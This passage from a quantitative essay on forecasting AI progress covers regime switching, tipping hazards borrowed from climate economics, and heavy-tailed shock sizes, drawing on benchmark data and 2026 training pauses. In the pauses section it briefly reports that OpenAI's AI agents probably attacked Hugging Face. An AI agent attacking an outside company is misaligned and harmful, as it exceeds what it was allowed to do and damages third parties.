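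The available series also measure AI imperfectly. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner et al., 2020) lists the difficulty of measuring progress among the field's main problems, along with the variety and constant change of AI applications. Progress was easier to measure in chess because players had used the same rating scale for decades. This allowed Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig to extrapolate the ratings of the best programs since 1965 and correctly predict that a program would overtake the human champion in 1997.

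AI benchmarks change much more often. If capability doubles every four months, a new scoring rule that cuts recent results by a fifth looks like a loss of about 1.3 months of progress. When systems score near a benchmark's maximum, further improvements in capability barely raise scores, so progress appears to stall. Replacing the benchmark with a harder one can make progress appear to restart suddenly.

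Publication dates create jumps too. Li and colleagues note that OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts from an internal model on 6 October 2026 and withdrew three the next day because of a sign error. A count of published results would show a huge jump one day and a small fall the next, though the research took longer than a day. Benchmark records have a milder form of this problem because they change only when a company releases a new system.

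Even with a perfect measure, large noise can hide small jumps. More frequent observations reduce the noise between them but not the size of a jump. With σ at 0.5, a two-year loss is 4 standard deviations of a year's noise and 14 of a month's. A half-year loss is only one standard deviation of a year's noise, so annual data would not reveal it. Merton had frequent price data, yet he acknowledged that other researchers explained the same extreme returns without jumps, such as with a variance that changes over time. Data from a few dozen AI systems, released months apart, can't distinguish jumps from such alternatives.

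Li and colleagues calculate how long an ideal observer would need to recognise an explosion. This observer sees every idea, knows the initial rate, and has to tell steady growth from acceleration of a known strength with an error rate of at most 5%. If each idea raises capability by 1%, the observer needs 130 ideas, which take 6.6 months on average and leave about 10 months before the explosion. If each idea doubles capability, the observer needs nine ideas, which take 17.3 months on average and leave only 1.7 months. Real observers know much less, so they would probably need longer.

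For these reasons, I would use AI capability data to estimate only the drift and, roughly, the noise of a jump-diffusion model, after correcting for changes in benchmarks. The rate and size of shocks should come from longer records of wars, financial crises and supply failures, together with a separate judgement about how strongly each would affect AI.

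## Markov switching between fast, stalled and disrupted progress

A war or a funding collapse can change the pace of progress for years, whereas a jump is instantaneous. Regime-switching models represent such periods as a few states, each with its own speed of progress, and move between them at random. The forecaster may not be sure which state applies today, so the method also estimates the current state from noisy data.

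### Hamilton's hidden states

The economist James Hamilton introduced the best-known version in 1989 to describe American recessions. In his model the economy is always in a state of high or low growth, but nobody observes the state directly. According to the software company Estima's manual, growth in each quarter equals the average for the current state, plus an adjustment for how far growth in the previous four quarters was from the averages for their states, plus random noise. Hamilton estimated that output grew by about 1.2% a quarter in the high state and shrank by about 0.4% in the low one.

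A transition matrix lists the chances of moving between states. Hamilton's estimates were roughly as follows.

| | High growth next quarter | Low growth next quarter |
|---|---|---|
| High growth now | 90% | 10% |
| Low growth now | 25% | 75% |

These chances depend only on the current state, so the sequence of states is a Markov chain. If the chance of staying in a state is p, the state lasts 1 / (1 − p) periods on average. High growth therefore lasts about ten quarters here, and low growth about four. The disaster model of Nakamura and colleagues has the same structure.

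*Regime-Switching Models* (Hamilton, 2005) argues that a full model of a change in growth rate should include the random process that produced it, because nobody could have predicted the change with certainty. Hamilton finds the simpler approach of fitting one growth rate up to some date and another after it unsatisfactory because it omits this process. In the fuller model, a permanent change is the special case in which the probability of leaving the new state is zero. For financial crises and changes of policy, he thinks it usually makes more sense to allow a return to the earlier state.

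### Estimating the current state

Suppose AI progress is either fast (speed 1) or stalled (speed 0). As in the standard example, it enters a stall at a rate of 0.05 a year and leaves at a rate of 0.5 a year. These rates give a 1.2% chance of moving from fast to stalled over one quarter and an 11.7% chance of moving back. Each quarter, a forecaster measures the speed with an error that has a standard deviation of 0.5.

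Hamilton's filter turns these measurements into probabilities, one quarter at a time. Let ξᵢ be the probability that progress was in state i last quarter, and pᵢⱼ the chance of moving from state i to state j. Before the new measurement comes in, the probability of being in state j is

predictedⱼ = Σᵢ ξᵢ × pᵢⱼ

The forecaster then works out ηⱼ, which is how likely the new measurement, y, would be in each state. If errors follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and vⱼ is the speed in state j, ηⱼ is proportional to e^(−(y − vⱼ)² / 2σ²). The last step multiplies the two numbers and rescales the results so that they add up to one:

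new ξⱼ = predictedⱼ × ηⱼ / Σₖ (predictedₖ × ηₖ)

A forecaster who is certain that progress was fast last quarter predicts a 1.2% chance of a stall this quarter. If they then measure no progress, the probability rises to 8%, because a reading of zero is 7.4 times as likely in a stall as in the fast state. A second flat quarter raises it to 40%, a third to 80% and a fourth to 95%. Because stalls are rare and the measurements are poor, it takes most of a year to be reasonably sure that progress has stopped.

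The starting probabilities matter at first. One option Hamilton lists is to use the long-run share of time the process spends in each state, which here is 9% for the stall. The first flat quarter would then raise the probability of a stall to 42%.

Later data can also change the probabilities estimated for earlier quarters, and economists call the revised figures smoothed probabilities. After four flat quarters, the probability that the first of them was already part of a stall rises from 8% to 82%.

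So far we have assumed that the forecaster knows the speeds, the error and the transition probabilities. The denominator of the last formula measures how likely each observation was, so the forecaster can estimate these values by searching for the ones that make the whole record most likely.

### Two states and the stall model

In continuous time, a state lasts for one divided by its exit rate, so the fast state lasts 20 years on average and a stall lasts 2. In the long run, moves into the stall have to balance moves out of it:

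0.05 × (share of time fast) = 0.5 × (share of time stalled)

The two shares add up to one, so progress spends 9.1% of its time stalled and its average speed is 0.91.

The mean time to arrival from a fast start is 5.5 years. This model is the standard example in different notation, so the whole distribution of arrival dates is the same as in the stall model.

With the new notation, a forecast can start from any state. When five years of work remain, the mean time to arrival is 5.5 years if progress is still fast and 7.5 years if it has already stalled. A forecaster who has seen two flat quarters and thinks there is a 40% chance that progress has stalled should expect arrival in 0.6 × 5.5 + 0.4 × 7.5 = 6.3 years on average. In the plain stall model, the forecaster would have to assume either that a stall had begun or that it had not.

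### Adding a disrupted state

A third state can represent a long period in which laboratories keep working with fewer chips, less money or fewer staff. Suppose the speed in this state is 0.3. The table gives illustrative annual transition rates.

| From | To fast | To stalled | To disrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | – | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Stalled | 0.2 | – | 0.3 |
| Disrupted | 0.2 | 0.05 | – |

Interruptions still begin at a total rate of 0.05 a year, but stalled progress now becomes disrupted more often than it returns directly to normal. This could happen if investors had already left when a government lifted a ban on AI research.

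The same balancing rule gives the long-run share of time in each state. Progress leaves the fast state at a rate of 0.05 and returns at 0.2 from either of the other states, so it is fast 80% of the time. Setting the rate of moves into the stalled state equal to the rate of moves out splits the remaining 20% into 4.7% stalled and 15.3% disrupted. The average speed is 0.80 × 1 + 0.153 × 0.3, or about 0.85.

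Dividing five years of work by this average speed gives 5.9 years, which is slightly too long for a forecast that starts in the fast state. The exact means come from a set of linked equations. Let mᵢ(w) be the mean time to the milestone from state i with w years of work left, and let qᵢⱼ be the transition rate from i to j. Then

vᵢ × mᵢ′(w) = 1 + Σⱼ qᵢⱼ × (mⱼ(w) − mᵢ(w))

The left side is the rate at which the expected wait shrinks as work gets done. On the right, the 1 represents the passing of calendar time, and the sum is the wait added or saved by a change of state. The wait is zero when no work remains and the speed is above zero.

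| Current state | Speed | Average stay (years) | Long-run share of time | Mean arrival with 5 years of work left (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 1 | 20 | 80% | 5.7 |
| Stalled | 0 | 2 | 5% | 9.7 |
| Disrupted | 0.3 | 4 | 15% | 9.0 |

Starting in the disrupted state delays progress almost as much as starting in a stall, because disruption lasts twice as long. A forecaster who models only complete stalls could therefore miss much of the delay.

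### Evidence that AI progress changes speed

AI research has been through at least two long slumps in funding and interest, known as AI winters. The first, which historians usually date from about 1974 to 1980, followed a critical 1973 report by the mathematician James Lighthill to the British government's science funders, and cuts by the American defence research agency DARPA. The second began in 1987, when the market for specialised AI computers collapsed, and lasted into the 1990s as companies lost interest in the rule-based programs of the time.

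AI has had two winters since the field's founding in 1956. With roughly 55 years spent outside them, that implies an entry rate of about 0.036 a year, close to the 0.05 in the standard example, but a count of two is compatible with any rate from 0.004 to 0.13. Through both winters, computers kept getting faster and the chess ratings that Russell and Norvig extrapolated rose steadily enough to forecast from, so the winters look more like the disrupted state than the stalled one. The field also depended largely on government grants then, and the rate may be different now that private investors fund most frontier work.

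More recent data show a change in the other direction. Epoch AI looked for a break in its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. From 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025, Epoch kept the 17 that set a new record and fitted two straight lines that meet at a break, trying 5,000 possible dates. The best fit put the break on 8 April 2024, with growth of 8.3 points a year before it and 15.5 after. Epoch reports this as a 90% acceleration, though these two slopes give 87%.

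Resampling the data gave 90% intervals of 1.3 to 3.1 for the ratio of the two speeds and March 2023 to August 2024 for the date of the break. The two-line model beat a single line in 80 to 90% of the resampled datasets, depending on how heavily the test penalised extra parameters. This is decent evidence that progress sped up, but weaker evidence for a sudden switch, because Epoch did not compare the two-line model with a smooth curve.

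Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) made that comparison by testing how well eight kinds of curve predicted later results on four measures. Three measures had accelerated, and a pair of straight lines predicted them best, with one line for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and one for all other models. Several smoothly accelerating curves also predicted well, so the data do not rule them out. The fourth measure, a set of machine-learning problems that allows five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. The three accelerating measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically and laboratories have concentrated their training.

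A switch and a curve lead to very different forecasts, because progress stays at its new constant speed after a switch but keeps accelerating along a curve. In a later update, Epoch AI found that the record score had risen in a straight line since September 2024, by 14 points a year, which favours the switch. If progress returned to its old pace, a milestone five years away at 15.5 points a year would take 9.3 years.

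METR (2026) found a similar pattern in time horizons. The doubling time was 196 days over the whole record from 2019, 131 days from 2023 and 89 days from 2024. These periods overlap, so the figures do not describe three separate regimes. They also depend on the choice of test tasks. When METR revised its tasks, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, because estimates for older models went down and those for recent models went up. The 95% interval for the new figure is 107 to 161 days, which ends just below the old figure. Poleg's chart of METR's results up to April 2026 gives 129 days since 2023, so later models hardly changed that trend.

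### One frontier, several laboratories

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes a more recent acceleration inside one company. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributes most of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research and is sure that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

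Outsiders cannot fully check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also warned that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, in which case part of the speedup is a return to normal.

A late-2026 post on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* offers a different explanation. OpenAI's models roughly doubled their pace of progress in 2024 and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025, each only once. The overall record followed OpenAI after the first break and Anthropic after the second. On this view, both companies switched to large-scale training of reasoning models, but Anthropic did so later.

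The two explanations require different models. If nostalgebraist is right, each laboratory has its own hidden state, and the leading laboratory sets the frontier. A stall at one laboratory then delays the frontier only until a rival overtakes it. If METR is right, the acceleration comes from the feedback loop that smooth takeoff models already contain, so adding a faster state would count the same effect twice.

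The choice between a jump and a change of regime can depend on unpublished results. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi says he thinks Anthropic's unreleased models rule out a single step up at one model, Mythos, with the pace otherwise unchanged. He accepts that someone who saw only the company's public models could argue for it.

### The 2026 training pauses

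In the summer of 2026, two leading AI companies deliberately paused some of their training. In July, OpenAI found that its AI agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Its post *Path to Astra* (September 2026) reports that, for two weeks, it paused the reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) that prepares models for deployment, and that it delayed its largest planned run of this kind until 28 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) reports that the company paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. In late September, OpenAI announced a wider pause for its most capable models, to last until it was confident that it had additional safeguards.

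In the standard example, only 2% of stalls last two weeks or less. The summer pauses were also partial, so they are a different kind of event from the example's two-year stalls and poor evidence about how often those stalls happen.

Public benchmarks could not have detected a pause of this length. At Epoch's recent rate, two weeks of lost progress amounts to 0.6 points on the Capabilities Index, but the uncertainty interval for Gemini 3 Pro, the highest-scoring model in the December 2025 data, is about 7 points wide. On METR's scale, with an 89-day doubling time, the same loss shortens the time horizon by about 10%, while the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 runs from 170 to 729 minutes. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities are becoming harder to measure, which would make the filter slower to detect a stall.

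The available figures show no obvious slowdown. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) notes that Anthropic's chief executive was calling for the industry to slow down during METR's assessment, so such a call does not indicate that progress has changed state. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks at OpenAI that agents could complete alone rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. Comparing only those two months could easily miss a short stall between them.

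In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam reads OpenAI's data less favourably. He finds that the length of real research tasks its agents complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's trend predict. He attributes this to real work being messier than benchmarks, and he compares the data with forecasts rather than with the months before the pauses. OpenAI also reports that recorded work on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September, and picked up after the July incident, partly because existing researchers moved to it. That shift could slow capability research a little, but it would not appear in a list of announced pauses.

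### Too few switches to estimate

Hamilton notes that most records contain few changes of state, so transition probabilities are hard to estimate and most researchers use only two or three states. The AI record contains perhaps one or two changes in the benchmark era, all towards faster progress. These data provide almost no evidence about how often progress stalls or how long it takes to recover.

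Testing whether there is more than one state is difficult. If there is only one, the probability of switching to another has no true value, and the usual statistical test gives misleading results. Epoch's comparison has a similar weakness. If no break happened, the break date has no true value either, and a search over 5,000 dates will find an apparent improvement by chance more often than the standard penalties for extra parameters allow for.

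The benchmark record contains no major war, so a model fitted to it would estimate the entry rate for a war state at zero. Without a war state, a filter would classify the first months of a war as noise or a stall. The forecaster therefore has to add the state by hand. An entry rate of 3.7% a year and an average length of six years can come from the macroeconomic record, but the speed of 0.3 remains a guess.

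Another limit is that the chance of leaving a state in a Markov chain does not depend on how long that state has lasted. In the standard example, a stall that has lasted five years will still last another two years on average. A legal moratorium with an end date does not behave like that, and a war may not either.

Semi-Markov models remove this restriction. They draw the length of each stay in a state from any distribution the forecaster chooses, and use the transition probabilities only to pick the next state. The table compares three distributions with the same two-year mean, all of which give a mean arrival time of 5.5 years.

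| Length of a stall | Standard deviation of arrival (years) | Expected time left after a one-year stall (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Always 2 years | 1.0 | 1 |
| Exponential, mean 2 years | 1.4 | 2 |
| 80% last 6 months, 20% last 8 years | 1.8 | 7 |

With the mixed distribution, a forecaster should become much more pessimistic once a stall passes six months, because it must then be one of the eight-year stalls. The average stall length is enough to calculate the mean arrival date, but the late tail of arrival dates depends on the whole distribution of stall lengths.

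A forecaster can also build some memory into an ordinary Markov chain by adding states. Hamilton does this to let growth depend on the previous state as well as the current one. Splitting a stall into two stages that average one year each makes very short and very long stalls rarer, and lowers the standard deviation of the arrival time from 1.4 to 1.2 years. The same filter still works, with one more state to track.

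In all these versions, the chance of a switch depends at most on the current state and the time already spent in it. Hamilton's equations still work if that chance also depends on outside conditions, such as how advanced AI has become, but one or two recorded switches are too few to estimate how strong the dependence is.

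## Tipping hazards from climate economics

Climate economists also have to estimate the risk of events that history has hardly recorded, such as tipping points. At a tipping point, part of the climate system, such as an ice sheet, shifts irreversibly into a different state. Some economists make the probability of tipping rise with temperature. A takeoff forecaster could similarly replace the standard example's constant hazard rate with one that rises with an outside condition such as geopolitical tension.

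### Why DICE has no abrupt change

An integrated assessment model puts the economy and the climate into one set of equations. Production releases carbon, carbon warms the planet, and warming reduces production. The best-known such model is DICE, which William Nordhaus first built in 1992. A single planner in the model chooses the world's consumption and emissions cuts to maximise long-run welfare.

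In the 2007 version of DICE, warming of T degrees Celsius multiplies output by

1 / (1 + 0.00284 × T²)

In DICE, three degrees of warming cost 2.5% of output, and six degrees cost 9.3%. The damage grows smoothly and depends only on the current temperature, so it would vanish if the planet cooled, whereas a melted ice sheet would not grow back. DICE is also deterministic, as Cai (2025) explains in *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models*. Users can change its parameters, but no random event can occur during a run, and the same is true of the smooth takeoff models.

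Some economists tried to represent tipping points by making the damage curve steeper. Martin Weitzman, for example, proposed an extra term that removes half of output at six degrees. *Stochastic integrated assessment of climate tipping points* (Lontzek, Cai and colleagues, 2015) compared steeper curves with a random tipping event. Both raised the optimal carbon tax. The extra tax grew faster than the original tax with steeper curves, but only about half as fast as the original with a random event, so more of the response came early. A random event can happen long before the planet gets very hot, and in 1% of the paper's simulations it had happened by 2038.

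### A hazard that rises with temperature

Cai, Judd and Lontzek (2015), in *The Social Cost of Carbon with Economic and Climate Risks*, added random tipping to DICE and called the result DSICE. (Cai and Lontzek published a later version in 2019.) In any year before tipping has begun, the probability that it begins is

p = 1 − exp(−λ × max(0, T − T₀))

T₀ is the temperature below which tipping cannot happen. Above it, the hazard rate rises by λ for each extra degree, and the exponential converts that rate into a probability for the year. Lontzek and colleagues set λ at 0.0025 by default, which gives a risk of about 0.25% a year at one degree above T₀ and 0.5% at two degrees above.

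Lontzek and colleagues derived this value from an earlier survey, in which 52 climate scientists gave ranges for the probability of various tipping points by 2200 under each of three temperature paths. For the middle path, which reaches about three degrees of warming, Lontzek and colleagues put the chance of at least one of five tipping events at 64%. If H is the sum of the yearly hazards up to 2200, then 1 − e^(−H) = 0.64, so H is about 1.02. They then solved for the λ that gives this sum along the middle path.

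Average answers for the other two paths gave nearly the same λ, which supports the assumption that the hazard rises linearly. Individual scientists agreed much less, with values on the coolest path ranging from 0.001 for the optimists to 0.0053 for the pessimists. The 64% is the midpoint of a range from 37% to 91%, which Lontzek and colleagues got by cutting off the highest answers. Nobody has measured the default, so I would treat it as a rough summary of expert opinion.

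### From the trigger to the full damage

Ice sheets take centuries to melt, so most of the damage comes long after the trigger. Cai, Judd and Lontzek divide the process into four temporary stages and a permanent final one, with damage increasing at each step. The length of each temporary stage is exponentially distributed. In their benchmark, the four temporary stages together last 50 years on average, with a standard deviation of 25 years.

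The size of the final damage is also uncertain. It averages 5% of world output, and the model picks one of three possible levels at random when tipping begins. Three levels with five stages each, plus the state before tipping, make 16 states. These form a Markov chain like those in regime-switching models, except that the rate at which tipping begins depends on temperature and tipping is irreversible.

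Lontzek and colleagues used a simpler version in which damage rises linearly to 10% of output over exactly 50 years. Slower onset reduced the extra carbon tax, and they concluded that earlier studies that assumed instant damage had set the tax too high. In Cai, Judd and Lontzek's model, slower onset also reduced the cost of emitting a tonne of carbon. With a high hazard and a final loss fixed at 10%, that cost was $480 if damage took 5 years to develop and $259 if it took 200.

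### What tipping does to the price of carbon

These studies report their results as the social cost of carbon, the present value of the damage from one more tonne of emissions. It normally equals the best carbon tax. The table compares the social cost of carbon with and without tipping, keeping the planner's preferences the same.

| Study | Tipping risk | Price without tipping | Price with tipping | Ratio |
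|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lontzek and colleagues | One event, 10% of output | $37 per tonne of carbon | $56 per tonne of carbon | 1.5 |
| Cai, Judd and Lontzek | One event, 5% of output on average | $94 per tonne of carbon | $189 per tonne of carbon | 2.0 |
| Cai, Lenton and Lontzek | Five interacting events, 5–15% of output each | $36 per tonne of CO2 | $116 per tonne of CO2 | 3.2 |

The last row comes from *Risk of multiple interacting tipping points should encourage rapid CO2 emission reduction* (Cai, Lenton and Lontzek, 2016). Its prices are not directly comparable with the others because a tonne of carbon makes about 3.7 tonnes of CO2. The paper reports a nearly eightfold increase, from $15 to $116, but a factor of 2.4 comes from replacing DICE's preferences with a more general kind that separates dislike of risk from dislike of uneven consumption over time. Nakamura and colleagues used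 the same kind in their disaster model. With DICE's own preferences, the five tipping points raise the price only from $15 to $28. The fivefold increase that Cai, Judd and Lontzek report, from $38 to $189, also includes a change of preferences.

A forecast of arrival dates doesn't involve preferences, so none of these multipliers carries over to AI. The carbon price can also move in the opposite direction from the damage, falling sharply once a single tipping event has begun because cutting emissions can no longer prevent it. In an AI forecast, the start of a shock that delays a milestone would move the expected date later.

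One tipping event can also change the probability of another. In the five-event model, the melting of Greenland's ice makes a collapse of the Atlantic's main ocean circulation more likely. The price jumps when Greenland tips, because there is more reason to protect the circulation, and falls once the circulation collapses too. On average, these links raise today's price only from $109 to $116, but they matter much more in runs where one event sets off another.

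### Disputes over tipping models

In one version of Lemoine and Traeger's (2014) model, tipping instantly makes the climate more sensitive to carbon, and in another it instantly weakens the oceans and forests that absorb carbon. Either change causes extra warming, which makes further tipping more likely. The tipping points therefore interact through temperature, whereas in Cai, Lenton and Lontzek's model they affect each other's hazard rates directly.

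The DSICE modellers strongly dispute this design. Lontzek and colleagues argue that such feedbacks strengthen gradually rather than all at once. They also object that tipping becomes certain at 4.27 degrees in Lemoine and Traeger's baseline, although the surveyed scientists did not consider it certain even at higher temperatures. Cai (2020), in *The Role of Uncertainty in Controlling Climate Change*, adds that the model's solution method may have produced large numerical errors. These critics were promoting a rival model, but their objection to instant onset has good scientific support.

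The models also differ in whether tipping can occur in years when the temperature does not rise. Lemoine and Traeger rule it out, which makes sense if the threshold is fixed but unknown and the world has already reached the current temperature without tipping. In DSICE, the risk continues for as long as the planet stays warm.

In 2021, Simon Dietz and colleagues combined published models of eight tipping points and found a smaller effect. Their main estimate was that tipping points raise the social cost of carbon by about 25%, with roughly a 10% chance of more than doubling it. They also estimated that all the tipping points together would reduce consumption by about 1.4% at six degrees of warming. Steve Keen, Timothy Lenton and colleagues replied that the damage estimates were far too low to fit the scientific literature. Dietz and colleagues defended the work as informative but accepted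 that the figures were probably a lower bound.

### A hazard that follows geopolitical tension

To apply the formula to AI, let x(t) be an index of geopolitical tension, based perhaps on the number and severity of international crises. The event could be a war that cuts off advanced chips. Its hazard rate is

h(t) = λ × max(0, x(t) − x₀)

and the chance of no event by year t is e^(−H(t)), where H(t) is the total hazard up to that time, or the integral of h.

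Suppose tension stays at the safe level, x₀, for 2 years and then rises by one point a year, with λ at 0.02. The hazard is zero for the first 2 years and then rises by 0.02 each year, so the cumulative hazard from year 2 onward is H(t) = 0.01 × (t − 2)². H(t) is 0.09 at year 5, which gives a 91% chance of no event by then, and 0.64 at year 10, which gives a 53% chance.

The next table compares this with the standard example's constant hazard. It shows the chance that at least one event occurs before a milestone.

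| Undisturbed years to the milestone | Constant hazard of 0.05 a year | Rising hazard |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 14% | 1% |
| 5 | 22% | 9% |
| 7 | 30% | 22% |
| 10 | 39% | 47% |
| 15 | 53% | 82% |

A rising hazard mostly interrupts runs that reach the milestone late. Suppose half of a smooth model's runs reach it in 3 years and half in 10. The 10-year runs make up 98% of interrupted runs under the rising hazard, compared with 74% under the constant hazard. The interruptions delay these slow runs further, which lengthens the forecast's late tail.

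A constant rate chosen to match the ten-year risk would overstate the near-term risk. A rate of 0.064 a year also gives a 53% chance of no event in ten years, but it implies a 27% chance of an event within five years, three times the true figure.

The forecaster could estimate λ by the same method as Lontzek and colleagues, showing experts a path for tension and asking them for the chance of a war within ten years. If they answered 47% for the path above, λ would be 0.02. The forecaster could then test the formula on a second path, with tension rising half as fast. The formula predicts a 27% chance of war for that path, so an answer of 10% would mean that the hazard does not rise linearly with tension.

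Nobody knows the future path of tension, so the forecaster should average the results over several paths. If the hazard is equally likely to stay at zero or to rise by 0.04 a year each year, its average path is the same as before. But the chance of no event in ten years rises from 53% to 64%, because an event can't happen if the hazard stays at zero. After a few years, the forecaster would also know which path the hazard was following, and could update the forecast even if no war had occurred.

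The dispute about temperature thresholds also matters for modeling war risk. Suppose tension stops rising in year 10 but remains high. With the DSICE formula, the chance of war is still 15% in each following year. With a fixed hidden threshold, it drops to zero, because the world has already survived that level of tension. The continuing hazard seems more realistic, since an accident or a change of leader can start a war without an increase in tension.

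The geographic concentration of chip production needs different treatment because it mainly affects the size of a shock. Suppose an earthquake has a 1% chance each year of stopping production at any one site. If all production is at one site, the annual chance of losing all of it is 1%. If production is split equally among four distant sites, the annual chance of losing at least a quarter is 3.9%, but the chance of losing at least half is only 0.06%. Concentration therefore raises the hazard of a large loss and lowers the hazard of a small one. A modeller has to decide how large a loss counts as the event before using concentration as x.

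### Slow onset and linked shocks

A shock that takes effect gradually may barely delay a milestone that is already close. Suppose a war eventually halves the speed of AI progress permanently. If the full slowdown begins at once, a milestone with one year of work left arrives a year late. If speed instead falls in a straight line over two years, as it might while laboratories use up spare chips, the same milestone arrives two months late. A milestone with five years of work left arrives five years late if the slowdown is immediate and four years late if it is gradual.

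Random stages, like those in DSICE, suit cases where the forecaster doesn't know how long the decline will take. Each stage becomes another state in a regime-switching model and has its own speed.

Links between different shocks are easy to add as well. Suppose a war has a hazard rate of 0.02 a year and a collapse in AI investment has a rate of 0.03. If they are independent, the chance that both begin within five years is 1.3%. If a war raises the rate for a collapse to 0.3, the chance of both is 5.1%. The chance of at least one is 22% either way, because the link has no effect until the first shock has occurred. A record of first shocks alone would therefore provide no evidence about the link. (Self-exciting processes apply the same idea to repeated shocks of one kind.)

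### Limits of the climate analogy

Unlike climate tipping, which is irreversible, most shocks to AI are temporary, so a forecaster who borrows the DSICE stages should add a transition back to normal speed.

In DSICE the event also happens only once, whereas wars and supply failures can recur. If a stall extended a run from year 10 to year 12, the rising hazard above would reach 0.20 a year by the end. A simulation that allowed only one event would leave out this additional risk.

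Climate scientists can base their judgements on physics and the Earth's history. No comparable theory connects a tension index to the chance of war, so experts' answers about λ would have a weaker basis. The two fields differ less in how well they can estimate damage. Cai, Lenton and Lontzek call the final damage the most problematic part of their calibration, because few scientific or economic estimates exist. Forecasters of AI shocks would have much the same problem in estimating how far a war would slow research.

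The models also differ in purpose. DSICE finds the best policy, so it must solve for the planner's choice in every possible state of the climate and economy, which took Cai, Judd and Lontzek a few million processor-hours on a supercomputer. They also limited the size of random growth shocks, partly to keep extremely unlikely outcomes from dominating the results, a problem Weitzman raised in what he called the dismal theorem.

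Forecasting dates requires only simulation. For each month, the computer updates the tension index, calculates the chance of an event and draws a random number to decide whether one begins. It then sets the speed of progress for the current stage and adds that month's progress to the total. The run ends when the total reaches five years of undisturbed work. Thousands of runs would take little time on an ordinary computer.

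The time step should be short. If the program updates tension only at the start of each year, it gives a 57% chance of no event in ten years instead of 53%, because it misses the increase in tension during each year. DICE has a similar problem. Cai notes that its optimal carbon tax can be up to about 50% higher with ten-year steps than with annual steps.

A simulation with a fixed tension path omits how people respond to the risk. The planner in DSICE invests more and cuts emissions before anything has tipped. AI companies might likewise stockpile chips or pay for factories in safer countries as tension rose, which would cost money early but reduce the damage from a war. Rapid AI progress could also raise tension between rival states. The modeller would then have to calculate tension within each run, and the fastest runs could have the highest hazard.

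## The size of rare shocks: power laws and extreme value theory

A hazard rate describes when shocks happen, but a forecast also needs their sizes. The standard example draws the length of each stall from an exponential distribution, which makes very long stalls almost impossible. Records of wars and epidemics contain much more extreme events than such a distribution would produce. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (Clauset, Walter and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median interstate war since 1823 killed 7,900 people in battle, while the Second World War killed 16.6 million. In a list of 95 wars, that war alone adds about 175,000 deaths to the average, and this addition is 22 times the median. The average therefore doesn't describe a typical war or the worst one, and another very large war would change it again.

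Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that deals with rare, large events. It uses mainly the largest events on record to estimate how quickly events become rarer as they get larger.

### Power laws and infinite averages

Under a power law, the chance that an event is larger than x is

P(X > x) = (m / x)^α

for any x above a minimum size, m. A smaller exponent, α, means a heavier tail, with more extreme events. Statisticians call this the Pareto distribution.

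Under a power law, doubling x always divides the chance of exceeding x by 2^α. If the exponent is 1.5, stalls of more than 2 years are 2.8 times rarer than stalls of more than 1, and stalls of more than 20 years are also 2.8 times rarer than stalls of more than 10. With the standard example's exponential stalls, stalls of more than 2 years are 1.6 times rarer than stalls of more than 1, but stalls of more than 20 years are 148 times rarer than stalls of more than 10.

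The mean of a power law is α × m / (α − 1) if α is above 1, and infinite otherwise. The variance is infinite unless α is above 2. Any sample has a finite average, but when α is 1 or less, that average never settles as the sample grows, because occasionally an event outweighs everything before it. When α is between 1 and 2, the average settles slowly, and small samples usually underestimate the mean. When α is 1.5, the longest 1% of stalls account for 22% of the time lost, compared with 6% for stalls whose lengths are exponentially distributed. A sample of 20 stalls has an 82% chance of including none of that longest 1%.

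The α in the formula above is the exponent for the chance of exceeding x. Some papers instead report α + 1, because the density, which is the height of the curve at x, falls as x^−(α + 1). A reported exponent of 1.5 therefore implies a finite mean under the first convention and an infinite mean under the second.

### Peaks over threshold

Few quantities follow a power law over their whole range. The peaks-over-threshold method ignores the ordinary events. It keeps only those above a high threshold, u, and fits a curve to the amounts by which they exceed it. James Pickands, August Balkema and Laurens de Haan showed in the 1970s that, for a large class of distributions, these excesses approximately follow the generalised Pareto distribution:

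P(X − u > w, given X > u) = (1 + ξw / σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here σ sets the scale and ξ the shape. If ξ is positive, the far tail is a power law with α = 1/ξ. If ξ is zero, the distribution is exponential with mean σ. If ξ is negative, there is a largest possible event. A forecaster can therefore use data to estimate ξ, rather than assume in advance that the tail is heavy, thin or bounded.

Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, applied the method to conflicts with more than 25,000 deaths and estimated ξ at 1.5 and σ at about 90,600. With these values, 15% of such conflicts kill more than a million people and 3.3% kill more than ten million.

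A threshold set too low includes ordinary events that don't follow the tail's pattern, and one set too high leaves too few events to fit. One check is to plot the average excess over the threshold against the threshold u. For a power law with α above 1, the plot is a rising line with height u / (α − 1), and for an exponential distribution it is flat. Another check is to raise the threshold and see whether the estimated shape changes. Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021), in *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, varied the threshold over a 40-fold range and found almost the same shape, though the estimate became less certain as higher thresholds left less data.

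If the tail is a pure power law, the Hill estimator gives α directly:

1/α = average of log(xᵢ / u)

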